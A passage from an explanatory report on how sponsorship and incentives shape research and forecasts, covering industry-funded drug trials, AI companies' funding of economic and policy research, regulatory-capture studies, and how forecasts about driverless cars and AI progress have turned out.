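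If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, we would expect about 64 out of 100 industry studies to find the same. If 50 of the independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, we would expect about 67 of the industry studies to do so. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. The evidence on harms was very weak, with an interval so wide that the true difference could be in either direction.

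The last row is surprising because the industry studies were better at blinding, which means keeping patients, doctors or assessors from knowing who received the real treatment. The reviewers found no difference in how the two groups of studies assigned patients at random, concealed those assignments, followed patients up or reported the outcomes they had measured. Checking each trial for the usual flaws would therefore not have revealed the source of the gap. The reviewers concluded that standard checks cannot explain the industry bias.

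One possible explanation is that a company can test its drug against a weak rival, or against nothing, in a trial that is otherwise perfectly run. Another is that it can withhold disappointing trials, which skews the published record even if every published trial is free of flaws. Suppose half of all trials favour the drug, whoever funds them. If companies publish all their favourable trials but withhold two in five of the unfavourable ones, then 50 favourable and 30 unfavourable trials are published out of every 100 they run. That makes 62.5% of their published trials favourable, or 1.25 times the rate among other trials, which is nearly the whole gap that Cochrane measured.

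Another, innocent explanation is that companies may pay for large trials mainly when they already have good reason to think the drug works. The reviewers compared existing studies, whose sponsors were not assigned at random, so the ratio of 1.27 doesn't show how much of the gap comes from each cause.

The weaker match between results and conclusions is harder to explain innocently, because the data are in the paper and the conclusions go beyond them. But only six papers measured this, and the confidence interval comes close to 1.

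### Do interview studies have the same problem?

In some ways, interview studies should be more open to sponsor influence than drug trials. A drug trial usually has a protocol that fixes a measurable main outcome in advance, such as how many patients survived, and sponsors still seem to affect the findings. An interview study has no measured outcome and seldom a published protocol, so the analyst has more freedom to choose what to report. The drug reviewers could compare results with conclusions because both were published. Outsiders can't make that comparison when only the summary of an interview study is public.

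There are also reasons to expect less bias. A successful trial can bring a company years of sales, while a report based on ten interviews brings a day or two of press coverage, so the sponsor has less to gain from pressuring the researcher. The experts can complain publicly if a summary misrepresents them, at least when the report names them. Some sponsors also need accurate results. A company deciding whether to build a factory, for example, would lose money by paying for flattering ones. This need for accuracy protects studies a company commissions for its own planning much better than studies it launches at a conference.

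The direction of the effect probably carries over to interview studies, because a sponsor of either kind of research can choose the topic and decide whether to publish. The size of the effect does not carry over, so it would make no sense to mark down an interview study by 27%. Calculating a ratio for interview studies would require a definition of a favourable finding and a set of independent studies on the same questions, and most commissioned studies have no independent counterpart.

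### OpenAI's economic research

Companies that develop AI now fund a lot of research on its effects, and most arguments about that research concern which topics are studied and what gets published. The companies in the cases below faced the same choices, though none of these cases is an interview study.

In December 2025 *WIRED* reported that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish findings about the economic harm AI might do. Anonymous sources told the magazine that the company preferred to publicise positive results, such as a finding that its products save users 40 to 60 minutes a day. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham left in September, telling colleagues in a farewell message that his team was torn between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. At least one other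 member of the team had left. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* adds that the chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, which would put the researchers under the executive responsible for relations with governments.

OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesman, Rob Friedlander, told *WIRED* that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji in 2024 and that the team's analysis was rigorous. In an internal message, the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects, but that it was "not just a research institution" and people expected it to take responsibility for outcomes because it had put the technology into the world. Kwon's argument is coherent, but it also supports part of the complaint, because a company that weighs the consequences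 of publishing is not judging the work on quality alone.

According to Saunders in *AI Politics 13*, the journalist Jasmine Sun reported in the *New York Times* in spring 2026 that Lehane had ended or sidelined several studies. Citing anonymous sources, she wrote that the studies covered AI's environmental impact, the gender gap in ChatGPT use, the urban-rural gap, ChatGPT's effect on users' career decisions, and long-run economic forecasts. Lehane said on the record that OpenAI wanted to do "applied physics, not theoretical physics".

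Nobody outside the company can tell how serious this is, because the studies are not public. Saunders, a critic of OpenAI's policy, concedes that there are respectable reasons to avoid long-run forecasts about so new a technology. But a count of users by sex or region hardly seems theoretical. OpenAI can decide for itself what to do with its economic research. Saunders points out that drug companies left failed trials unpublished for decades until reforms forced them to disclose more, and that compliance is still only partial.

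### Paying outside researchers

OpenAI has since paid more outside researchers. In June 2026 it launched a research exchange, which it said would produce "credible, independent evidence" on how AI affects workers and firms. Its call for proposals offered each project $25,000, a further $7,500 a month for a research assistant, and access to data on how people use its products (OpenAI, 2026). A six-month project would therefore receive $70,000. OpenAI says the economists in the first group come from universities including Chicago, Yale, Columbia and Berkeley.

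Under the terms, OpenAI gives preference to proposals that fit its priority questions, including some that are awkward for the company, such as which jobs AI is displacing and whether it concentrates markets. Researchers keep their independence in study design and analysis, but they must sign a non-disclosure agreement to see the data. They must also share interim findings with OpenAI's team and publish through an "agreed OpenAI review path". OpenAI says the review will ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context".

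Checking for privacy is reasonable, since the data come from millions of people. "Appropriate context" is vaguer. A sponsor could use it to correct a misunderstanding or to insist on a softer abstract. The call for proposals does not settle who decides if the two sides disagree, though the signed contracts may. A clause letting the researcher publish after, say, 60 days, whatever OpenAI thought of the findings, would remove most of the worry.

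OpenAI also gives money to policy organisations. In August 2026, its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* announced grants to 14 projects in the United States, the European Union, Brazil, Singapore and South Korea. The projects share $1 million, an average of about $71,000, and up to $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models. The American recipients come from across the political spectrum (Chalfant, *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*, 2026). The conservative American Enterprise Institute will work with the liberal Urban Institute on AI and jobs, and the Tax Foundation will study how governments could raise revenue as AI changes the economy.

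OpenAI invited the recipients to challenge its assumptions. It will not report results until 2027, so nobody can yet judge whether they have. So far, it has influenced the research through the choice of topics and recipients. The grants grew out of a policy paper that OpenAI published in April, and applicants proposed work on similar ideas. Two of the projects will examine a "Right to AI", which would probably bring AI companies more users. None of the 14 summaries mentions a study of OpenAI's own conduct.

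More than 400 people and organisations applied for 14 places. Even if only one applicant in 25 already shared the sponsor's views, the sponsor could have filled every place with people who did, and they could all then have written exactly what they believed. There is no evidence that OpenAI chose this way, and the mix of politics among the recipients counts against it. But a statement that the researchers worked independently would be true either way, so it doesn't show how they were chosen.

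### Research on industry influence

Two studies of how AI companies influence policy are useful here, partly because they have weaknesses of their own.

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues carried out 17 interviews in early 2024 about regulatory capture, which they define as industry influence that leads to policy against the public interest. They spoke for 40 to 60 minutes each with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. In 15 of the interviews, experts named agenda-setting as an important channel of influence, meaning that companies steer which problems and solutions policymakers discuss. Lobbying and other advocacy came up in 13 interviews, and influence through academia in 10.

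The interviewees described how companies can influence academic research without anyone falsifying a result. Companies fund laboratories, and university researchers depend on them for the computing power needed to study large models, so the research shifts towards questions that interest the companies. One former congressional staffer said that a company doesn't need to pay people to change their minds, because it can support those who already agree with it.

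This is also an interview study, with the limits of one. The interviewer showed people a table of possible channels before asking which mattered, so the counts partly reflect the table. Wei and colleagues found the interviewees through lists, web searches and referrals. Even if they had been a random sample, ten out of 17 would be compatible with anything from 33% to 82% of the field. The researchers defended the sample size by citing other studies that had reached saturation with as few people, which is no evidence that theirs did.

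Wei and colleagues also chose not to contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. This protects against one kind of bias but may introduce another, because company staff could have disputed or explained some of the accounts. BritainThinks, by contrast, gave half its panel to industry. Both reports disclosed these choices, so readers can allow for them. Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy, which suggests that they were not simply collecting accusations.

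In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 ways in which companies can capture regulation, including lobbying, hiring former officials, funding research and publishing speculative studies. They looked for these in 100 news articles and counted 249 instances. Two people labelled each article separately. At first they chose exactly the same labels for 21 articles, shared at least one label for 44, and agreed on none for 35. They settled the differences by discussion and dropped any label on which they could not agree.

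That much initial disagreement shows how far the count depends on judgment, which is unsurprising with labels like "hyping technologies" and "playing victim". The count also depends on the choice of articles. Members of a private discussion forum had shared 25 of them, and the researchers picked the other 75, all from Reuters, because they were about AI regulation. They found capture in 64 of those 75, but we would expect a high figure from articles chosen that way.

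The two teams also define capture differently. Wei and colleagues say it requires a policy that harms the public, and they regard some industry involvement as inevitable and desirable. Birhane and colleagues count tactics that can enable capture, whether or not policy changed. They acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs or its effects, yet they conclude that policymakers should treat it as an emergency. They may be right, but a count of tactics in news stories cannot establish that, so even a paper with no company sponsor can draw conclusions that go beyond its evidence.

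### Sponsors with data, and critics with money

The strongest argument for company-funded research is that companies often have information nobody else can get. Only OpenAI can see how a billion people use ChatGPT, and an economist who refuses to work with the company must study ChatGPT's effects less directly. *State of Independent Technology Research 2026*, from the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, reports that 72% of the independent AI researchers surveyed called developers' lack of transparency a major barrier. They were members of the coalition, which campaigns for access, so the figure for all researchers may be lower. The complaint supports the companies' case as well as the campaigners', because if the data exist only inside a company, research done with its help may be better than none.

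Industry funding can improve research, as the better blinding in industry's drug trials suggests. Sponsors can also fund research that makes them look bad. Saunders contrasts OpenAI with its rival Anthropic, which has published research on users who regretted handing personal decisions to its model, Claude, and on junior engineers who worked little faster with its coding tool and understood their work less well. He adds that Anthropic is selective too, and that publishing bad results is part of its brand. eWeek reported that David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, went further and accused the company of "fear-mongering" to win favourable regulation. Whether or not he was right, unfavourable findings can also serve a sponsor's interests.

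Critics of AI companies also fund work. The paper's acknowledgments list grants to Birhane's laboratory at Trinity College Dublin from several philanthropic foundations, including the MacArthur Foundation and Luminate. A foundation can choose topics and people as a company can, though it usually has no product to sell.

Tani (2025), *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, describes a dispute over such funding. In autumn 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against non-profit groups that criticised it. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places young journalists in newsrooms, paid the reporter's salary. One of the centre's funders is the Future of Life Institute, which warns about the risks of AI and appeared in the story. After OpenAI complained privately, NBC added a note disclosing the connection.

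The centre says its funders have no influence over what its fellows write, and people at several newsrooms told Tani that their own editors direct the fellows. Tani still thinks editors should be wary of accepting reporters paid by a group with a point of view. NBC should have disclosed the link from the start, for the same reason that Direct Line should have disclosed its partnerships with three of the experts' employers in its press release.

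But by Tani's account, OpenAI objected to who had paid for the story, not to the reporting. Whether the company sent those threats is a matter of fact, and the groups that received them could show them to anyone, whoever paid the reporter. Nobody can check Intel's US$7 trillion forecast that way before 2050. Until then readers have only its assumptions to go on, so who chose them matters much more than who paid for the story.

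## How forecasts about driverless cars turned out

Many forecasts about driverless cars, unlike Intel's, were for dates that have already passed. The experts in Direct Line's study said in 2018 that the cars would reach Britain in about 2021 at the earliest. Carmakers, technology companies and university researchers had been publishing similar dates for years, mostly for the United States.

Hopes for driverless cars go back at least to 1939, when General Motors showed visitors a future of self-driving traffic at its "Futurama" exhibit. From the 1960s to the 1990s, engineers planned "automated highways" on which cars would drive themselves close together, and they usually expected the technology to be ready within ten years. In 2016 the technology researcher Jameson Wetmore remarked that at every point in the previous 50 years someone had said driverless cars were 20 years away.

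### Counting the forecasts

The fullest count of forecasts comes from Agrawal, Schuster and colleagues, in *Building on the Past to Help Prepare the Workforce for the Future*. They searched for journal articles published between 1990 and September 2022, and for reports by government agencies and research organisations. Of the 633 articles they read in full, 100 contained a forecast about passenger vehicles in the United States or worldwide. Most of these forecasts were taken from other sources, so the researchers traced them to their origins and identified 43 sources and 67 original forecasts. Several reports that give the same date may therefore be repeating a single forecast.

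Six of the 67 forecasts concerned automated highways. Of the rest, 8 predicted when the technology would work, 27 when people could buy or use it, and 26 its future share of the market. The median time to availability was six years from publication, using the earliest date when a source gave a range. Only seven availability forecasts gave a range, and the median for their later dates was ten years. The median time to availability was five years for Level 4 automation and 13 for Level 5, though each figure rests on only seven or eight forecasts.

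Agrawal and colleagues collected company predictions separately, from news articles and press releases published between January 2010 and September 2022. There were too many for a systematic search, so they looked for predictions from all the major companies operating in the United States and warned that the sample might be biased. The median predicted time until the vehicles became available was 4.5 years for private cars (20 predictions) and 3.5 years for ride-hailing, taxi and delivery services (10 predictions). Six more predictions, about the technology alone, had a median of 1.5 years.

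No forecast of mass deployment had come true, regardless of who made it. Of the 36 company predictions, Agrawal and colleagues marked 23 as missed by September 2022, and nearly all the others were not yet due.

The median company prediction put driverless cars four years away, compared with six in the published literature. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that companies' financial interests made them more hopeful, and that outsiders lacked current information about the technology. The comparison is rough because they collected the two sets of predictions in different ways. The two-year gap is small compared with the error in both sets. A city planner who used the literature's median in 2015 instead of the companies' would have prepared for 2021 rather than 2019, and mass deployment came in neither year.

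Direct Line's ten interviews fit the same pattern. The companies' median forecast for taxis was 3.5 years. Counted from 2018, that means 2021 or 2022, roughly the date the industry was already announcing.

### Six company predictions

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving car project, 2014: his son would never need a driving licence, because self-driving cars would be everywhere by 2019 | Missed |
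| Mark Fields, Ford's chief executive, 2015: self-driving cars would be available in predefined areas by 2020, though not necessarily from Ford | Arguably met, by Waymo |
| BMW, 2016: production of Level 3 to Level 5 cars would start in 2021 | Missed |
| Cruise, General Motors' self-driving unit, 2017: a "commercial launch at scale" in cities by 2019 | Missed; General Motors stopped funding its taxi business in 2024 |
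| Ford and its partner Argo AI, 2017: Level 4 cars for ride-hailing would be in production by 2021 | Missed; Ford gave up on full self-driving in 2022 |
| Tesla, 2019: owners' cars would run as driverless taxis by 2020 | Missed |

Fields's prediction is the hardest to judge. Agrawal and colleagues count it as a failed prediction about private cars. But in October 2020 Waymo, which began as Google's project, opened its driverless taxis to the public in part of the Phoenix area. If "available" includes taxis, Fields was right about the industry, and wrong only if people thought he meant cars they could buy.

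Urmson became much more cautious. In 2019, by then running the start-up Aurora, he said there might be thousands of automated vehicles on the road by 2024. Waymo alone had about 4,000 in October 2026, so his second forecast was at most about two years too early. Some people in the industry were doubtful all along. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2018 that a car able to drive in any condition without human help would never exist.

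### Driverless taxis in late 2026

Waymo now gives more than half a million driverless rides a week, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026). It operates in 15 American cities. In February it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026).

The service runs within set areas, which Waymo extends piece by piece. On 14 October it began letting anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa hail a ride (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). Later that month it added nearly 250 square miles across five markets (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026). Uber carries passengers in other companies' automated cars. Its chief executive said in August that these cars were running in seven cities and might be in 15 by the end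 of the year (Yildirim, *'They've Had Their Fair Share of Issues'*, 2026).

China's services are also large, with more than 250,000 commercial rides a week according to *Where to next?*, a survey report from the consulting firm McKinsey. The best-known operator, Baidu's Apollo Go, had a presence in 30 cities by October, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on Baidu's results. That count includes places such as London and Hong Kong where the company is only testing. Apollo Go's cars drove about 34 million kilometres from July to September. Waymo's drove about 54 million in California alone, although passengers were on board for only about half of that distance.

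Waymo's growth has been uneven. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses the state regulator's data to show that the company gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September, 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% above the April peak. Waymo still loses money, but outsiders cannot tell how much because, as Hong notes, the division of Alphabet (Google's parent company) that contains it includes other businesses. That division lost $2.05 billion from July to September on revenue of $372 million.

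In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three of them had driven into a construction closure on US 101, and the next day another had tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo had suspended freeway rides in May over similar incidents and resumed them in July. In response to the ban, it paused freeway rides in every city, but its taxis kept using ordinary streets.

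Many forecasters had expected cars to drive themselves on freeways before city streets. The engineers who planned automated highways assumed this because freeways have no pedestrians or junctions. In the 2010s, Volvo gave 2021 as its date for self-driving on highways, and the parts maker Continental gave 2025. Waymo's cars instead learned to handle city traffic first, and in late 2026 they still could not deal reliably with roadworks on a freeway.

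### Right about the taxis, wrong about the scale

Forecasters who expected Level 4 taxis in mapped areas were right about the technology, and some were off by only a few years. The forecasts were wrong about how many there would be and who would own them.

Most of the 2030 market-share forecasts that Agrawal and colleagues found put automated vehicles at 10–25% of all vehicles on the road, and nearly all of them were about Level 4 or 5. RethinkX, a research group, forecast in 2017 that Level 5 vehicles would account for 95% of vehicle use by 2031. S&P Global's forecast for 2030 to 2040 was among the most cautious. The low end of its range was 2% of new vehicles, which would be more than 300,000 cars a year in the United States alone.

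Americans own roughly 290 million vehicles, so 10% would be 29 million. Waymo has about 4,000 and wants 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to sources in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). If it met that target and then quintupled its fleet every year, it would have 2.5 million cars at the end of 2030, less than 1% of the vehicles Americans own.

Waymo's share of driving is larger than its share of vehicles, because a taxi covers more miles than a private car, but it is still tiny. Californians drive roughly 80 billion miles in three months. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles there from July to September, or about one mile in 2,400.

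The quickest way for the 2030 forecasts to come true would be a software update that made millions of existing private cars driverless. Tesla has been fitting its cars with hardware for that purpose since 2016, but it missed all six of the software deadlines from 2016 to 2021 that Agrawal and colleagues recorded. A sudden increase in driverless cars is possible, but a transport ministry should not plan for one based on the old forecasts.

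### How McKinsey's experts moved their dates

McKinsey has surveyed leaders of the self-driving industry three times, so readers can follow how expectations changed.

| Milestone | Date expected in the 2023 survey | Date expected in the next survey |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis at large scale worldwide | 2029 | 2030 |
| City pilots of Level 4 private cars | 2030 | 2032 |
| Fully driverless trucks commercially viable | 2031 | 2032 |

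Forecast dates that keep slipping can mean that the experts learn nothing, or that the technology is coming more slowly than they hoped. The length of the expected wait helps to tell these apart. The later report is undated, but if its survey took place in 2025, two years after the previous one, the expected wait fell from six years to five for large-scale driverless taxis and from eight to seven for trucks, and stayed at seven for private cars. Over those two years, the experts would have come about one year closer to their dates for taxis and trucks, but no closer to their date for private cars.

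Respondents also lowered their expectations for private cars. In 2023, 52% expected the mass market in 2035 to centre on Level 3 or higher. Level 3 cars drive themselves in some conditions but need a driver who can take over when asked. In the later survey only 39% expected this, and the largest group, 49%, chose "Level 2+", advanced driver assistance that the driver still has to supervise. Level 2+ falls well short of the driverless family car that BMW and Nissan were promising in 2016.

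McKinsey's respondents work in the industry, and the firm sells advice to it, so both have some interest in optimistic forecasts. The respondents' forecasts became more pessimistic anyway, which makes the change more believable. However, "at large scale" is undefined, so one reader could count Waymo's half a million rides a week while another could require service in a hundred cities.

### A sceptic who keeps score

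On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes Roomba vacuum cleaners, posted a list of predictions with dates on his blog and promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050. He thought the public and the press expected too much of self-driving cars, and he gave many of his dates as "no earlier than" a particular year.

Some forecasts have held up well. Brooks said that driverless taxis would not reach ten major American cities before 2025, and Waymo passed ten in 2026. He also said they would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest cities before 2028. Waymo operates in 15 and lists 15 more as next, so that forecast seems likely to hold too.

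He was badly wrong about how well the taxis would work. He predicted that, before 2032, no driverless taxi service in a major American city would take riders between any two points they chose, even within a limited area. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in 2024.

Brooks has objected in his annual reviews that these services depend on people who help the cars remotely. According to Hubbard's figures, Waymo's remote staff helped its Californian cars 161,824 times from July to September, about four times per 100 rides or once every 200 miles. Brooks's prediction was about a taxi service with no driver, and passengers have such a service, though a strict reader could say that the cars are not fully independent.

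Brooks's errors are easy to find because he wrote down what would count as one. He and Direct Line's experts both gave an earliest date, but the experts' date was only about three years away. Brooks chose 2032, which left much more time for events to contradict him.

People inside the industry were also too pessimistic. Agrawal and colleagues report that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, said in 2022 that the technology needed for deployment was 20 to 30 years away. In 2025, Zoox opened driverless rides to the public in Las Vegas. It may have meant deployment everywhere, which could still take that long, but a reader in 2022 could not have known that.

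### Why so many dates were too early

Many forecasters never specified what they were forecasting. When a source did not give the level of automation, Agrawal and colleagues had to infer it from the context. Cruise gave no number for "at scale", and Urmson gave none for "everywhere". A chief executive could have a small Level 4 service in mind while the audience imagined every household owning a driverless car.

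Forecasters also mistook demonstrations for products. Google revealed in 2010 that its cars had been driving on Californian roads with a safety driver, and in 2015 it gave its first ride with nobody at the wheel, in Austin, Texas. Waymo took five more years to open a public service and another six to reach 15 cities, though anyone who read about the Austin ride could reasonably have thought the hard part was over. A demonstration needs one suitable route on one good day, whereas a taxi service has to deal with every closed lane and police roadblock in its area, including the two kinds of situation that led to the ban in California.

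The early dates also left out cost. McKinsey's experts now rank high costs as their biggest problem, ahead of liability and regulation. They estimate that a city taxi system needs more than $3 billion in software investment before it is ready for the market. McKinsey suggests that experts had underestimated the cost of getting from tests to a commercial service. Ford took a $2.7 billion loss when it abandoned its plans in 2022.

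Agrawal and colleagues call the lack of a consistent regulatory framework in the United States the most critical barrier. Only 19 states had passed laws on testing by July 2022. But the lack of a law doesn't always stop a company. Existing rules let Google test in California in 2010 as long as someone sat ready to take over, and Waymo opened its service in Phoenix while federal guidance on automated vehicles was still voluntary. In Britain, the permit process explains more of the delay.

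Companies also had good reasons to name an early year. Several named 2021 when announcing a new partnership. Volvo did so with Uber in 2016, BMW with Intel and the camera-system maker Mobileye the same year, and Hyundai with Aurora in 2018. A date that close helps attract investors and engineers, while a chief executive who said 2035 would have seemed to be falling behind. The embarrassment of missing the date comes years later and may fall on someone else. Mark Fields, for example, left Ford in 2017, three years before his prediction came due.

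These incentives cannot explain why university researchers and government agencies, who had no cars to sell, also predicted driverless cars far too early. Agrawal and colleagues think these forecasters relied on how quickly earlier inventions, such as digital cameras and smartphones, had spread. Those were poor guides for driverless cars, which can injure people when they fail and have to be prepared separately for the streets of each new city.

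## How forecasts about AI turned out

Most people who forecast driverless cars expected them too soon, as did early forecasters of human-level AI. In recent years, however, AI has mostly reached milestones years before forecasters expected.

### Ninety-five predictions

Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 study of 95 predictions about AI found that experts' predictions "contradict each other considerably" and resemble older ones that had already failed. It also found that expert and non-expert predictions were similar, but that finding is doubtful. AI Impacts estimates that the predicted dates span about a century. If one expert says 2030 and another says 2100, at least one is wrong by 35 years or more.

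Some of the experts were predicting different things. AI Impacts gives the example of two researchers asked when AI would be roughly as good as humans. Pei Wang took this to mean a machine that processes information on roughly the same principles as a person, while Nils Nilsson preferred to ask when machines would be able to do about 80% of human jobs. People may also mean different things by the year they predict, such as the year when AI becomes more likely than not or the year when it is almost certain.

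### Scoring the 2016 survey

In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers how many years it would be until each of 32 narrow tasks, such as writing good Python code or folding laundry, had a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do the task in less than a year if it chose to. Levermore (2023) checked the median answers six and a half years later in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*. Because a feasible task could still take a laboratory up to a year, he counted the tasks that researchers had expected to be feasible within five and a half years.

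| Task | Year by which researchers gave it a 50% chance | Levermore's verdict, February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | Met |
| Win at the video game StarCraft | 2021 | Not met |
| Fold laundry as well as humans | 2022 | Not met |
| Write good Python code | 2026 | Met |
| Win the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | Not met |
| Prove and generate top theorems | 2066 | Not met |

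Levermore judged that 10 of the 32 tasks had become feasible, while the researchers' forecasts implied about 9. He gives the forecasts a Brier score of 0.21, better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. (Another copy of his post with the same date gives 0.19, but applying his method to the forecasts in his table gives 0.21.) The researchers would have scored worse if they had expected everything to take one and a half times as long, or to come one and a half times as fast.

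His method is crude, as he acknowledges. He rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability in the question, so the Python forecast, a 10% chance after three years and 50% after ten, counts as 10%. Because AI could write good Python by 2023, that forecast scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. Six such surprises make up about 70% of the researchers' total penalty.

The score is also weak evidence of whether the researchers knew which tasks would come first. Someone who gave every task a 30% chance would have scored about 0.215, practically the same. Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random and got 0.31, which suggests that the researchers did know something about the order. But he shuffled them only once, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27.

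Another judge might have marked the tasks differently. Three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Levermore judged that AI could not yet write a high-school essay that would earn high marks. He put the plausible number of tasks met at 7 to 15. He could count only what laboratories had made public. He also warned that accuracy over a few years may not carry over to forecasts about the 2050s.

The wording of the survey question matters too. Researchers gave a median of ten years when asked how long it would take for AI to have an even chance of creating a top-forty song, but a 27.5% chance when asked how likely this was within ten years. Levermore scored only the answers to the first wording. The second often produced later forecasts, so its results might have looked more pessimistic.

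By 2023 AI had advanced faster than the researchers expected in text generation and coding, but more slowly in game playing and robotics. Their laundry forecast was too early, as were most driverless-car forecasts. Both concerned machines that have to handle physical objects.

### The mathematics forecasts

The researchers expected AI to manage the two mathematical tasks later than any of the others. In 2025 a Google DeepMind model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, with 35 points out of 42, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). In September 2026 AI solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which had a million-dollar prize. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped.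 Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that within about a week of the September result, 25 Fields Medal winners had signed a declaration about a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and their field.

The Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, is far easier than a Millennium problem, so a leading laboratory could almost certainly win it now, which is all the survey's definition of "feasible" requires. AI can also prove top theorems, about forty years before the date by which the researchers gave it a 50% chance of doing so. It is less clear whether AI can generate such theorems, because solving a famous problem doesn't show that a system can think of new theorems worth proving.

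AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to Grace and colleagues, the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 wave. Their date for the full automation of every occupation was much later, 2116, though a machine that beats people at every task ought to be able to do every job.

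The shift towards earlier dates did not go nearly far enough on mathematics. In the latest wave, in December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 researchers was that AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054, but AI did so within 21 months.

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked another group of experts a similar question in its survey series, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. They estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of them put it at about 81% or higher, and another quarter at about 30% or lower. An expert who said 81% now has a Brier score of 0.04 on that question, and one who said 30% has a score of 0.49. Before September 2026, an official could not have known which quarter to believe.

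Katja Grace, who has led all four waves of the AI Impacts survey, writes in an FAQ on its methodology that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and that people should treat them as rough estimates. Like Morgan and Henrion, she argues that informed guesses are often better than unstated ones.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

In March 2025, Todd argued that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, by 2030. In October 2026 he reviewed his own and other people's forecasts from the previous 18 months. Some came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which puts the same questions to AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The experts took time over their answers, spending a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

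| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
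| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most people who answered the FrontierMath question, but he did not expect 97% until 2030. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, as superforecasters had in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. AI experts did better but were still too slow, even though optimists are more likely to join the field. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Someone who assumed that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

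His conclusion favors his own earlier prediction of rapid progress, and he chose which forecasts to review. But anyone can check his figures, and he includes his own failures. He had given only a 7% chance of AI solving a Millennium-type problem by December 2027. He also thinks his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

Todd blames two mistakes for the errors in his early forecasts. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he guessed that it would continue at a rate about halfway between the old and the new, but the faster rate continued. He also misjudged how test scores rise. On the curve that scores tend to follow, a move from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, though it looks trivial.

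Forecasts made later could go out of date just as quickly. In April 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began a survey that asked how long a software task AI could complete, with 80% success, by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the best model at the time could do tasks that take a human expert an hour and a half. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR, the research organisation that runs the test, added a preview of Anthropic's new Mythos model to its results. According to Todd, AI reached the three-hour mark in April.

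Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI transforming its own development within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario and found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace they had described, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Revenue, however, was higher than forecast. The scenario put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

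In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. They all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Nobody can check that forecast yet, and the estimate behind it is uncertain. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

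### Forecasters with something to sell

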